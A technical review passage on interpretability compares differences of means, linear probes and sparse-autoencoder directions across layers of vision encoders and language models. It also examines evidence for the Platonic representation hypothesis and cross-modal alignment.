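The capsules contained 94% of new positive examples on average, but this is weak evidence for the method because almost any set of examples would give the same result. A new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of being farther from the central direction than all 50 earlier ones, and a 2 in 51 chance of being shorter or longer than all of them. Together, these exclude about 6% of new examples, even if the "concept" is a random collection of photographs.

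The more informative measure is the disentanglement score. If $\rho^+$ is the fraction of new positive examples inside the capsule and $\rho^-$ is the fraction of negative examples inside it, the score is

$$\text{Dis} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^+ + \rho^-} .$$

It is 1 if no negative examples fall inside the capsule, and 0.5 if positive and negative examples are equally likely to do so. The table gives averages over all layers.

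| Model | Concepts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image labels | 0.551 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image labels | 0.533 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B vision encoder, class token | Image labels | 0.530 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B vision encoder, patch tokens | Image labels | 0.506 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B vision encoder | Image labels | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Words | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Terms in maths problems | 0.607 |
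| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Categories of meaning | 0.566 |

The visual scores are barely above 0.5. A capsule that scores 0.551 and contains 94% of the positives also contains about 77% of the negatives, so a typical "dog" capsule in the smaller CLIP model would include most photographs without dogs. For words in the language model, a capsule that scores 0.786 would contain about 26% of the negatives.

The vision encoders may still represent the concepts despite these low scores. The central direction is an average of positive examples alone, so it mostly reflects what all activations have in common. A difference of means subtracts much of that. The boundary also depends on the most unusual example. When Tang and colleagues set the boundaries at the 80th percentile to exclude the most extreme examples, the visual scores rose by 0.061 on average, but the capsules lost about a third of the new positives.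 Karki and colleagues' probes could classify photographs using activations from CLIP's middle layers, so low disentanglement is compatible with high accuracy.

The opposite trends mentioned earlier come from these scores, which rise towards the last layers of several vision encoders and fall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, most steeply for words. Tang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch and found a change that may help explain the late rise. Between the tenth epoch and the end of training, the average angular width of the capsules in the final block shrank from about 0.6 to 0.28 in cosine distance, while it grew in the earlier blocks they measured. Training therefore pulled the examples of each concept together mainly at the end of the network, close to where CLIP compares images with captions.

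The fall in the language model has a more mundane explanation. A "word" concept here is a set of occurrences of one token or a few related tokens, and Tang and colleagues read the activation at the word itself. The embedding already identifies the word there, and later blocks can only mix in context. Such a concept is more like the colour of an image patch than like "dog" in a photograph, because colour is also present in the input. Neurons for colour also become rare with depth.

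The opposite trends may therefore come from the choice of concepts rather than from a difference between vision and language. The labels also differ, since the image labels count "zebra" and "zebras" as separate concepts, while the categories of meaning come from texts in which people marked the sense of each word. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model on the same concept, such as "dog" in photographs and in passages about dogs. It would read the passages at the final token, so that the language model, like the vision encoder, has to gather evidence from elsewhere in the input.

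## Do the three methods agree more in later layers?

There is no good evidence that the three methods generally agree more in later layers. The most relevant studies each compare only two of the methods, and none covers every layer of both a vision encoder and a language model. In one language model, mean differences and linear probes agree best at the first layer, worst in the middle and moderately well at the end. In one image classifier, SAEs capture labelled concepts better in the last stage than in earlier ones, although single latents don't match the concepts any more closely. The evidence on whether mean differences and SAEs agree more in later layers is indirect.

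### Means and probes across 28 layers

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) computed a difference of means and trained a logistic probe at every layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model that represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Both methods used the activation at the last token of each prompt to separate 200 maths problems from 200 trivia questions, roughly matched for length.

The cosine between the two vectors averages 0.85 over the 28 layers. It is about 0.99 at layer 1, falls to a minimum near layer 15, and rises to between 0.85 and 0.89 in the last layers. The paper gives the minimum as 0.73 in one place and as above 0.75 in another. The two methods agree more as the second half of the network progresses, but they still agree less in the last layers than at layer 1.

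At the first layer, the difference of means already separates new prompts with an AUROC of 0.992, and the probe's direction does so with 0.994, so this contrast shows almost no emergence across layers to compare the cosine with. A classifier that saw only word frequencies scored 0.991, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate the prompts, and the first block's attention can apparently bring enough of that information to the last token. The cosine might change quite differently across layers for a concept that starts near chance and becomes readable halfway through the network.

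Both methods can also classify near-perfectly at layer 15 and still give different directions for the concept. Suppose the class averages are 10 standard deviations apart and the scatter is the same in every direction. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.75 to the difference of means, the averages are still 7.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 examples.

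The 0.99 at layer 1 may be an artefact of activation length. If we multiply every activation by $c$, a probe can keep the same scores with weights $c$ times smaller, which cuts the penalty on large weights by a factor of $c^2$. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, because every block adds to them, and a tenfold increase in length would make a fixed penalty a hundred times weaker. Early probes would then be heavily regularised, which pulls them towards the difference of means, while the directions of later probes could differ more from it.

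Nabi describes the probe as having "unregularized-capacity", which leaves the strength of any penalty unclear, but the problem would remain even without a penalty. With classes of equal size and weights that start at zero, the first training step points exactly along the difference of means. The probe moves away from that direction more slowly when activations are short, so it stays close to it if training stops early. Rescaling each layer to the same average activation length, without changing the relative sizes of the coordinates, would show how much of the agreement in the early layers remains.

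This mechanism can explain the fall after layer 1 but not the recovery after layer 15, unless the activations get shorter again. Nabi suggests that later layers may organise the prompts in a narrower subspace suited to the task, but offers this only as a description. The small dataset also makes agreement more likely at every layer, because Nabi fitted 1,024 weights to at most 400 examples. As with the ResNet50 probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 10 images, so little data gives little basis for separating easy examples from hard ones.

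The differences of means and the probes do closely agree on how much the direction of the contrast changed when the model was trained further. Nabi repeated the analysis on a version of the model that others had trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, and compared each vector with its counterpart at the same layer of the original. The average cosine was 0.453 for the differences of means and 0.445 for the probes. Both curves were lowest, at about 0.17, around layer 15, where the two methods disagree most about the direction itself.

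### Labelled concepts and SAEs in ResNet-50

The closest evidence for vision comes from *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), which compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models at four depths of ResNet-50. A concept bottleneck model predicts labelled concepts from an activation, then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. Each concept has a weight vector much like that of a logistic probe, although training also favours weights that help identify the class.

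Rocchi and colleagues used 168 attributes of birds in CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species, and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet. At the end of each of the network's four stages, they averaged the activations over all positions in the image. They then trained a TopK SAE with four times as many latents as the activations had coordinates.

Three of their scores matter most here. For the geometric correlation, they find the concept vectors that correlate most strongly with each latent's decoder direction, then average those correlations over all latents. Coverage measures how much of the concept vectors $w_i$ one can rebuild by adding decoder directions with weights of zero or more:

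$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat w_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|w_i\|^2} ,$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the rebuilt version of $w_i$. Predictability, or $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the bottleneck model's concept scores that a linear map from the latents' activations can explain.

| Stage | Coordinates | CUB: correlation | CUB: coverage | CUB: $R^2$ | ImageNet: correlation | ImageNet: coverage | ImageNet: $R^2$ |
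|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.199 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.247 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.093 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.217 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.168 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.074 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.124 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Coverage and predictability are highest in the last stage, where the geometric correlation is lowest. These results are compatible because a dictionary's latents can combine to form a concept vector even if no single latent matches it. For example, two latents with decoder directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$ each have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the concept vector $(1, 0)$, but the two directions add up to it, so coverage is about 1.

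The geometric correlation is also an average over latents, not over concepts, and the SAE has 1,024 latents at stage 1 and 8,192 at stage 4. Most of the additional latents could represent things that nobody labelled, which would lower the average even if every labelled concept kept its best match.

Rocchi and colleagues suggest that early features are more generic and give the SAE fewer but clearer directions. A simpler explanation is that later layers are wider. Correlations between random vectors shrink with the square root of the number of coordinates, and stage 4 has eight times as many coordinates as stage 1, so they should be $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times smaller there. The measured correlation fell by a factor of 2.7 on CUB and 2.0 on ImageNet. Width alone could therefore explain nearly all of the fall on CUB, and on ImageNet the correlation may even have risen relative to chance. This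 is a rough estimate, because real activations don't use all their coordinates equally. Measuring a random baseline at each stage would settle the question.

### How much of the improvement comes from depth?

The rise in the other two scores also needs a correction. The SAEs had four latents per coordinate and a fixed fraction of active latents, so the later SAEs had more latents and more active ones. Rocchi and colleagues separately varied the size of the SAE at the last stage, which allows a fairer comparison. Each pair of rows below has the same number of latents and about the same number active at once.

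| Latents | Stage | CUB: coverage | CUB: $R^2$ | ImageNet: coverage | ImageNet: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

On ImageNet, predictability still rises steeply with depth, so the number of latents doesn't explain the rise. With 2,048 latents, however, coverage is nearly as low at stage 4 as at stage 2, and most of its jump to 0.71 in the first table comes from the larger dictionary.

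Coverage is a poor measure of agreement. At the last stage, SAEs with random weights had a coverage of 0.65 on CUB and 0.87 on ImageNet, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for trained SAEs of the same size. Random directions spread out more widely, so their combinations reach more of the space. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage means little without the other scores.

The perfect $R^2$ on CUB is suspicious too, because CUB has only about 6,000 training images. If the researchers fitted and scored the linear map on the same images, 8,192 latents could predict almost any set of scores perfectly. The $R^2$ at the last stage is 0.95 with 4,096 latents and 1.0000 with 8,192 or 16,384, which fits this explanation.

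Even a sound $R^2$ measures something weaker than agreement between vectors. The bottleneck model's scores depend on dot products with the activation, and an SAE that reconstructs the activation well must preserve those dot products, even if it spreads each concept over hundreds of latents. The rise on ImageNet therefore shows that latents in later layers retain more of the information the bottleneck model uses, but not that an SAE has a latent for "striped wing".

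The result may depend on the labels as much as on the depth. For both datasets, Rocchi and colleagues assigned concepts to whole classes by majority vote, so all photographs of a species have the same attributes, even if a wing is hidden in some of them. Each concept is therefore a set of classes that ResNet-50 learned to tell apart, and we expect such concepts to be most clearly separated at the last stage, just before the network chooses a class. The result may not extend to concepts that vary within a class, such as whether a bird is flying.

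### Different vectors with a similar arrangement

Vision-language models pass an image through a vision encoder and convert its output into tokens for a language model. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared probes with class averages only at this late conversion step, in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the average over all the activations from each class average, which gives a vector close to a difference of means.

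The colour probes classified at least 99.6% of test images correctly in all three models. The researchers then tried to make the models misreport the colour of objects in real photographs by replacing the part of each activation along one colour's vector with the same amount of another colour's vector.

| Vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Class averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

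The intervention was the same in both rows, so the two sets of vectors must differ substantially, even though the probes made almost no mistakes. But the two sets differ in more than method. Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on crowded scenes but computed the averages from pictures of a single shape. Each probe also used the same vector to choose which image tokens to weight and to score the result. A cleaner comparison would derive both sets of vectors from the same images and tokens.

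The choice of method had much less effect on which concepts had similar vectors. Across combinations of six colours and six shapes, such as "red square", vectors for objects that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than those for objects that shared neither, in all three models and with every extraction method. RSA could therefore show high agreement between methods whose vectors have very different effects in an intervention. This test is easy, however, because the grid of colours and shapes gives the concepts a strong structure that most methods should find.

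For the 36 combinations of colour and shape, the researchers also tested the probe vectors after keeping only the part of each that lay in the ten main directions of variation among the probes. Six colours and six shapes should need ten dimensions if they combine independently. The share of successful interventions rose from 0% to 44% in Qwen, from 2% to 47% in InternVL and from 0% to 18% in Gemma. The discarded parts had evidently interfered with the intervention, as we would expect if the probes used them to cancel noise. Class averages still did better in Qwen and Gemma (78% and 75%), but not in InternVL (36%).

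### Means and decoder directions

None of these studies measures the cosine between a difference of means and a decoder direction at every layer. We can still work out what would move it. Take the earlier example of ten latents that contribute equally to the difference of means. If every pair of their decoder directions has a cosine of $\rho$, instead of being at right angles, each latent's cosine with the difference of means is

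$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9\rho}{10}} .$$

This rises from 0.32 to 0.53 when $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.2. Agreement can therefore rise because the decoder directions of related latents overlap more, even if each latent contributes as much as before.

That overlap depends partly on the design of the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained SAEs with different constraints on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They measure the interaction between two latents as

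$$I_{ij} = (v_i \cdot v_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] ,$$

which is large only if the decoder directions overlap and the latents are active together.

In the most constrained design, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction. If two active latents overlap, each also picks up some of the other's contribution, and the reconstruction overshoots. Training reduces this error by moving the two directions apart. The whole dictionary doesn't become orthogonal, because the error doesn't arise between latents that are never active together. The overlap averaged over all pairs rose during training while the interaction measure fell from its peak.

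Most SAEs have separate encoder and decoder weights, so the encoder for one latent can ignore a neighbouring latent even when their decoder directions overlap. In such SAEs, latents that were often active together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions. Positive and negative interactions between latents amounted to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. A difference of means for "dog" could therefore match a "dog" latent better in one SAE design than in another, even on the same activations. Comparing SAEs of different designs at layers 5 and 20 would confuse the effect of design with the effect of depth.

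Noise in the estimated difference of means also limits its cosine with an SAE decoder direction. Gemma 2 models are natural candidates for this comparison because the Gemma Scope SAEs already exist. Henry found a half-data reliability of 0.760 at the peaks in Gemma-2-2B, which corresponds to only about 0.86 for the full 250 pairs. A decoder direction that matched the true difference of means perfectly would therefore have a cosine of only about $\sqrt{0.86} = 0.93$ with the estimate. The limit would be lower at layers with less separation.

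SAEs add noise to the comparison because different training seeds produce partly different latents. This noise seems to be lowest in the middle layers, where Paulo and Belrose found the most overlap between seeds. All else being equal, we would expect a single latent's match with the difference of means to be most reproducible there too.

### Cleaner classes could bring means and probes together

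In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of class structure in late layers, which they called neural collapse. When an image classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training images, the last-layer activations for each class shrink towards a single point. The class averages spread out until they are equally far apart, and the final classifier's weights line up with them.

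In this limit, mean differences and linear probes must agree about any concept that is a set of classes. Let $m_1, \dots, m_K$ be the class averages after subtracting their overall average, and let the concept consist of $p$ of the $K$ classes, sampled equally. By symmetry, the dot product of $m_i$ with the difference of means $d$ takes one value for all classes in the concept and another for all classes outside it. The variation within each group is therefore orthogonal to $d$. A probe has no correlated noise to cancel along $d$, so its direction is also $d$.

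An SAE need not join them. The simplest dictionary for $K$ points has one latent per class, with $m_i$ as its decoder direction. The cosine between such a latent and $d$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K - p}{p\,(K - 1)}} .$$

The cosine between an individual SAE latent and the mean-difference or probe direction is 1 for a concept with one class, but only 0.09 for "dog", which covers about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Means and probes could therefore agree perfectly at a supervised classifier's last layer while every individual latent is nearly orthogonal to both. The actual cosine should be higher, because real classifiers keep related breeds closer together than this model assumes, and an SAE may learn a general "dog" latent.

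Concepts that cut across the classes behave differently. Suppose a fully collapsed network was trained only on breed labels, and we compare dogs indoors with the same breeds outdoors. Both sets have the same average activation, so the true difference of means is zero and any difference we compute is noise. A probe trained on the same photographs might still find the same direction, because both methods would fit the same sampling noise.

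Partial collapse is a plausible explanation for the late improvement in ResNet-50, where the concepts are sets of classes. It is less obviously relevant to encoders trained without class labels, although Tang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained CLIP, whose concept regions tightened mainly in the final block. The captions may have acted partly as labels. Language models are further from the idealised case because the same passage can have many reasonable next words and training rarely comes close to eliminating errors.

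### Less noise pulls the pairs in opposite directions

Differences of means probably become less noisy wherever separation rises. Henry reports the average cosine between a concept's vector at the end of a zone and its vector at the next layer. It is 0.814 for a concept's first zone, 0.844 for the second, 0.863 for the third and 0.905 for the fourth. These averages exclude zones that end at the final layer, and the fourth covers only 12 cases. The increase could come from falling noise or from growth in the residual stream's norm, which would make each block's contribution a smaller share of the total.

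Less noise should raise the measured agreement between means and SAEs, because SAEs are trained on different data and their errors don't match the errors in the means.

Noise can have the opposite effect on means and probes that use the same examples, because both directions share the same sampling errors, which raises their cosine. As separation grows, these errors matter less and any real difference between the two directions becomes easier to see. If noise is the main reason agreement changes with depth, means and SAEs should therefore converge in later layers, while means and probes may diverge. If both cosines rise together, noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

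### Why agreement might fall just before the output

In a language model's last layers, preparing the next token could separate the methods even if the concept stays readable. Suppose that $d = (1, 0)$ at some layer and that the within-class scatter has variance 1 in every direction, so the probe and the difference of means agree exactly. The last blocks then add a component along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ that depends on the next word and has nothing to do with the concept. If its variance is 9, the covariance becomes $I + 9uu^\top$ and the best probe becomes

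$$\Sigma^{-1} d = d - 0.9\,(u \cdot d)\,u = (0.68, -0.43) .$$

The probe's cosine with $d$ drops from 1 to 0.84 because the probe has tilted away from the new source of variation. The class averages have not moved.

The methods can disagree for a different reason when a concept helps determine the next word. For example, positive and negative reviews would continue "The film was" with different adjectives. In late layers, the difference of means would then combine contributions from many likely words, while an SAE might represent those words with separate latents. The mean difference and the probe could still agree, even if no single latent had a direction close to either.

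Nabi's cosines don't fall in the last layers, possibly because the distinction between maths problems and trivia questions is still useful at the output. The model reads the last token of the prompt just before it starts to answer, and an answer to a maths problem probably opens differently from an answer to a trivia question. A contrast that doesn't affect the next word would be a better test. Both Henry and Tang and colleagues observed a loss of separation at the end, which is consistent with this account, but neither study compared methods there.

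The final layers of vision encoders serve other objectives, so agreement need not end the same way in CLIP as in a masked autoencoder.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive study would compute all three kinds of vector at every layer of several models. The vision encoders should share an architecture but differ in training, like the four vision transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues compared. The language models should come from at least two families. Every model would be tested on the same concepts, perhaps 60 in related groups such as animals, vehicles and materials, with equal numbers of photographs and passages for each concept.

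The researchers would split the examples into four parts to keep quirks of a shared sample from affecting the results. They would use one part to compute the difference of means, one to train the probe, one to choose the latent, and one for testing. They would choose latents by their activations, never by their cosines. At each layer they would train at least three SAEs with different seeds but the same design, number of latents and number active at once. A 28-layer language model would need at least 84 SAEs, and training them would take by far the most compute.

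They would also need to use a different form of the probe for each comparison. To compare it with decoder directions, they should convert the probe's weights into a pattern. They should keep the original weights when comparing it with the difference of means, because the conversion would hide the disagreement they want to measure. For that comparison, they should also rescale every layer's activations to the same average length and set the probe's penalty relative to that length.

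The main results would be the cosine for each pair of methods and the RSA score between their concept geometries, both plotted against relative depth. Each curve would need a chance level from shuffled labels and a ceiling from the reliabilities. Resampling the concepts would show whether the particular choice of concepts could explain a rise in agreement.

Four further tests would distinguish the explanations:

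- **Noise.** Use fewer examples for the difference of means where separation is high, so that its reliability is the same at every layer. If separation triples between two layers, for example, the later one should get a ninth as many. The covariance for the probe should still come from all the data, because a probe trained on fewer examples would move towards the means for the wrong reason. If the rise in agreement between means and SAEs disappears, noise caused it.
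- **The shape of the scatter.** Layers of one residual stream share their coordinates, so one can combine the difference of means from layer 5 with the within-class covariance from layer 20, and the other way round. If the late covariance brings the early difference of means and its probe together, the change lies in the scatter. If only the late difference of means does so, the concept itself has moved to a direction that the scatter affects less.
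- **The training labels.** Train two copies of one image classifier on the same photographs, one to name the object and the other to name the setting. If class structure drives the agreement, "dog" should show a late rise in the first copy and "beach" in the second. A rise for both concepts in both copies would suggest something more general.
- **The next token.** Follow each passage with one of two endings, such as "The animal in this story is a" or "The next page is number". The first makes "dog" relevant to the next word and the second doesn't. If preparation for the next token drives the methods apart, their agreement in the last layers should depend on the ending, while the middle layers should change much less.

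A rise in corrected agreement with depth would support general convergence if it appeared for all three pairs of methods, in both vision encoders and language models, and for concepts that the training labels don't define. If only one pair showed the rise, the result would apply just to those two methods, while a rise limited to labelled classes would be evidence about the effects of training.

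## Do vision encoders and language models arrive at the same concept geometry?

Separately trained vision encoders and language models arrange concepts in broadly similar ways, but the details are much less similar, and the similarity is weakest in their early layers. Some studies have found that images and text match from the first layer onwards in language models that receive images from a vision encoder. The match can appear that early because the encoder has finished processing the image before the language model's first layer.

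### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

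Their main evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues re-examine in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). We give $n$ images to a vision encoder and their captions to a language model. For image $i$, we list the $k$ other images with the most similar activations. For caption $i$, we list the $k$ most similar captions. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists,

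$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k} ,$$

averaged over all $i$. Like RSA, this works for models of different widths, but it ignores all distances except the shortest.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and set $k$ to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with DINOv2's. They took this as a sign that vision and language models were converging.

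### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In the original set-up, Koepke and colleagues obtained a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and the open language model OpenLlama-3B, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

They then kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or one shared neighbour for every 12 or 13 queries. Most of the remaining matches they inspected were near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed.

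In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. For a photo of a car, both might pick the only other car. In a large collection, the vision encoder can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car.

When Koepke and colleagues instead kept $k$ at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement stayed stable. The original test also used about 1% (ten neighbours out of 1,024), so it measured coarse similarity. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which also used neighbourhoods of about 1%. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for network size removed most signs of global convergence but left agreement between nearest neighbours.

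Searching a larger collection doesn't inevitably cause the drop. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision encoders still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. But the two models in each pair received identical inputs, whereas a caption usually omits details such as the pose of a car. Part of the drop could therefore come from missing information.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, using agreement among vision encoders as a reference. Longer captions raised the agreement between images and text, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

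| Measure | What it compares | Image–text agreement, relative to agreement among vision encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Mainly the widest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA on class averages | Distances between classes | about 84% |
| RSA within classes | Distances between images of one class | 77–85% |
| RSA on all images | All distances | 51–58% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise fine detail differently. The table only partly supports this, because relative agreement within classes is about as high as agreement on class averages. The low figure comes from ranking all the distances together. With 1,000 classes, about 99.9% of those are between images of different classes, such as a particular teapot and a particular dog. Vision encoders rank such distances consistently, but language models rank them differently.

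Averaging over the images in each class removes much of this disagreement. The RSA score for class averages is 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision encoders. This is the most relevant result for concept vectors, which are also averages over many examples, or close to it. The score may overstate the agreement, though, because the captions probably name many of the objects, and ImageNet's groups of related classes, such as its dog breeds, are easy for both kinds of model to detect.

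### Do better language models still agree more?

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend from 2024 has continued. They measured the agreement of 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the agreement of newer, stronger models.

On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the predictions had an $R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative $R^2$ means the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. Agreement had levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by HellaSwag, a test of common sense ($R^2$ of 0.30), or by the prediction of Wikipedia text ($R^2$ of 0.49).

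This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which predicts convergence when both kinds of model improve. Even the largest DINOv2 could limit how closely a better language model's geometry can match its own, and Koepke and colleagues leave testing improvements in both models together to later work.

They also identify a fault in the measure. One image can have many good captions, and one caption can fit many images. When they added up to 11 generated captions per image, or up to 12 generated images per caption, the score fell, even though they counted any caption or image from the right set as a match. The closest image to a given image may be another with the same caption, while the closest caption belongs to a different image. A low score can therefore reflect uneven numbers of images and captions.

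### At what depth do the two kinds of model match?

The nearest-neighbour studies pick the pair of layers that agrees best, so they don't show how agreement changes with depth. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared the layers of DINOv2 models with those of two families of language models, BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. None of these models was trained on images and text together.

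They used 1,000 photographs with captions. Let $X$ hold one layer's activations for the photographs and $Y$ another layer's activations for the captions, with one row per pair. They looked for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 ,$$

then used it to predict the caption activations for photographs they had held out. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over all coordinates of $Y$. They also fitted maps in the other direction, from captions to photographs.

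Scores were low for the earliest layers of both kinds of model and rose through the middle and later ones. But even early language layers predicted late vision layers fairly well, while early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly.

He and colleagues suggest that language models move beyond surface form sooner than vision models do. A simpler explanation may be that a caption's word embeddings already identify the objects in the picture, while a vision encoder has to infer them from pixels. He and colleagues also describe reading the class token for images. If they read it at every layer, the early vision layers would score poorly because the token has not yet gathered much information from the patches.

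A good linear prediction doesn't require the same geometry either, because $W$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two models could place "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" at quite different relative distances and still predict each other perfectly. He and colleagues repeated their main analyses with CKA, which is sensitive to such stretching, and report that the results held.

Their edits to the pictures and captions help show what the models share. Turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees lowered the scores only slightly. Removing the background lowered them more, and removing the foreground objects lowered them further still. When they reduced each caption to its nouns, the language model's activations still predicted the vision encoder's about as well as before. A language model's ability to predict DINOv2's activations therefore seems to depend mostly on which objects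 the caption names, which fits the evidence for coarse agreement.

Predictions from photographs to captions were more sensitive to changes in the captions. Keeping only the nouns lowered the scores moderately, and shuffling all the words lowered them much more. Shuffled captions still contain every noun, so missing nouns can't explain their lower scores. He et al. conclude that word order matters, but shuffling may add variation to the language model's activations that no photograph could predict.

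Averaging the activations for several captions of one photograph also raised the scores, up to about ten captions. Averaging, He and colleagues think, reveals a core of meaning that doesn't depend on the medium. But averaging also reduces noise, which would raise the scores by itself. Suppose half the variance of a caption's activation comes from the scene and half from the choice of words. A perfect prediction of the scene's part would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ with the activation. Averaging ten captions cuts the variance from wording to a tenth and raises the correlation to 0.95, with no change in what the models share.

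### After an encoder has processed the image

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about depth. They studied Gemma 3 4B, whose language model has 34 layers and receives images as tokens from a vision encoder.

One experiment computed a concept vector for "Jupiter" by taking the activation at the word and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words. It then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's activation at the same layer pointed in the same direction. GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, was asked what it depicted. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the vector from the text must have contained information about how Jupiter looks.

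When the question named the category, such as by asking which season the image showed, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the layer 1 images for animals, about half for activities, 70% for seasons and 30% for celebrations. It recognised almost none for famous people or nationalities at any layer. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time. When the question didn't name the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable.

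Some images contained the written name of the concept instead of a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many, so part of the match may be between a word and an image of that word in writing.

A test with ordinary photographs supports the early match. In the early layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were each closer to photos of their own fruit than to photos of the other. Around layers 15 to 22, both vectors were closer to random noise than to any photograph, and the synthesised images also became unrecognisable. In InternVL3 8B, another model of this type, the match did not collapse. An unrecognisable image may also mean that the optimisation failed, so the results give only a lower bound on how well text and images match.

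Earlier studies of such models found a match only from the middle layers onwards. A constant offset between image and text tokens may explain the difference, like the one that might hide a link between words and photographs in Karki and colleagues' encoders. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted a separate baseline from each type of token, which should remove the offset.

The match at layer 1 is consistent with the low scores that He and colleagues found in early layers of DINOv2. An image has already passed through an entire vision encoder when it reaches Gemma's first language layer, and Gemma's language layers have been trained to predict text from the resulting image tokens. In DINOv2's early layers, the image has passed through only part of the encoder, and DINOv2 was trained without text.

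*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examines image tokens, mainly in PaliGemma-3B. Before the first language layer, the tokens most similar to a token for part of a blueberry came from visually related patches, while the nearest neighbours of a word's embedding were mostly spelling variants of that word. This suggests that image tokens and word embeddings are organised differently, but the example patches were chosen by hand.

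The image tokens also changed little over the first ten of PaliGemma's 18 language layers. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the model's predictions hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.20). Copying text activations the same way changed the predictions drastically (34.23). They infer that image tokens already have their meaning when they enter the language model, while the model has to build up the meaning of text.

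The copying experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. The text activations include the last position, where the model computes its answer, so overwriting them late in the network will ruin the prediction. If the model had already extracted the information it needed from the image tokens, overwriting them would do little damage, however much they had changed. PaliGemma's encoder also learned from images paired with text, so its output may resemble language for a reason that doesn't apply to DINOv2.

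### Which concepts do vision models share?

A single similarity score for two whole spaces doesn't identify the concepts they share. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison concept by concept for four separately trained vision transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP, an MAE and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

They define a concept as a cluster of image patches with similar activations, which need not lie along a direction or have a name. They score how strongly each patch belongs to each cluster. To compare two models, they take every pair of patches and check whether the two patches are about as close in one model's clusters as in the other's. If every patch belonged to exactly one cluster, the result would be the share of pairs that are in the same cluster in both models or in different clusters in both. They can then compute a similar distance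 between any two clusters.

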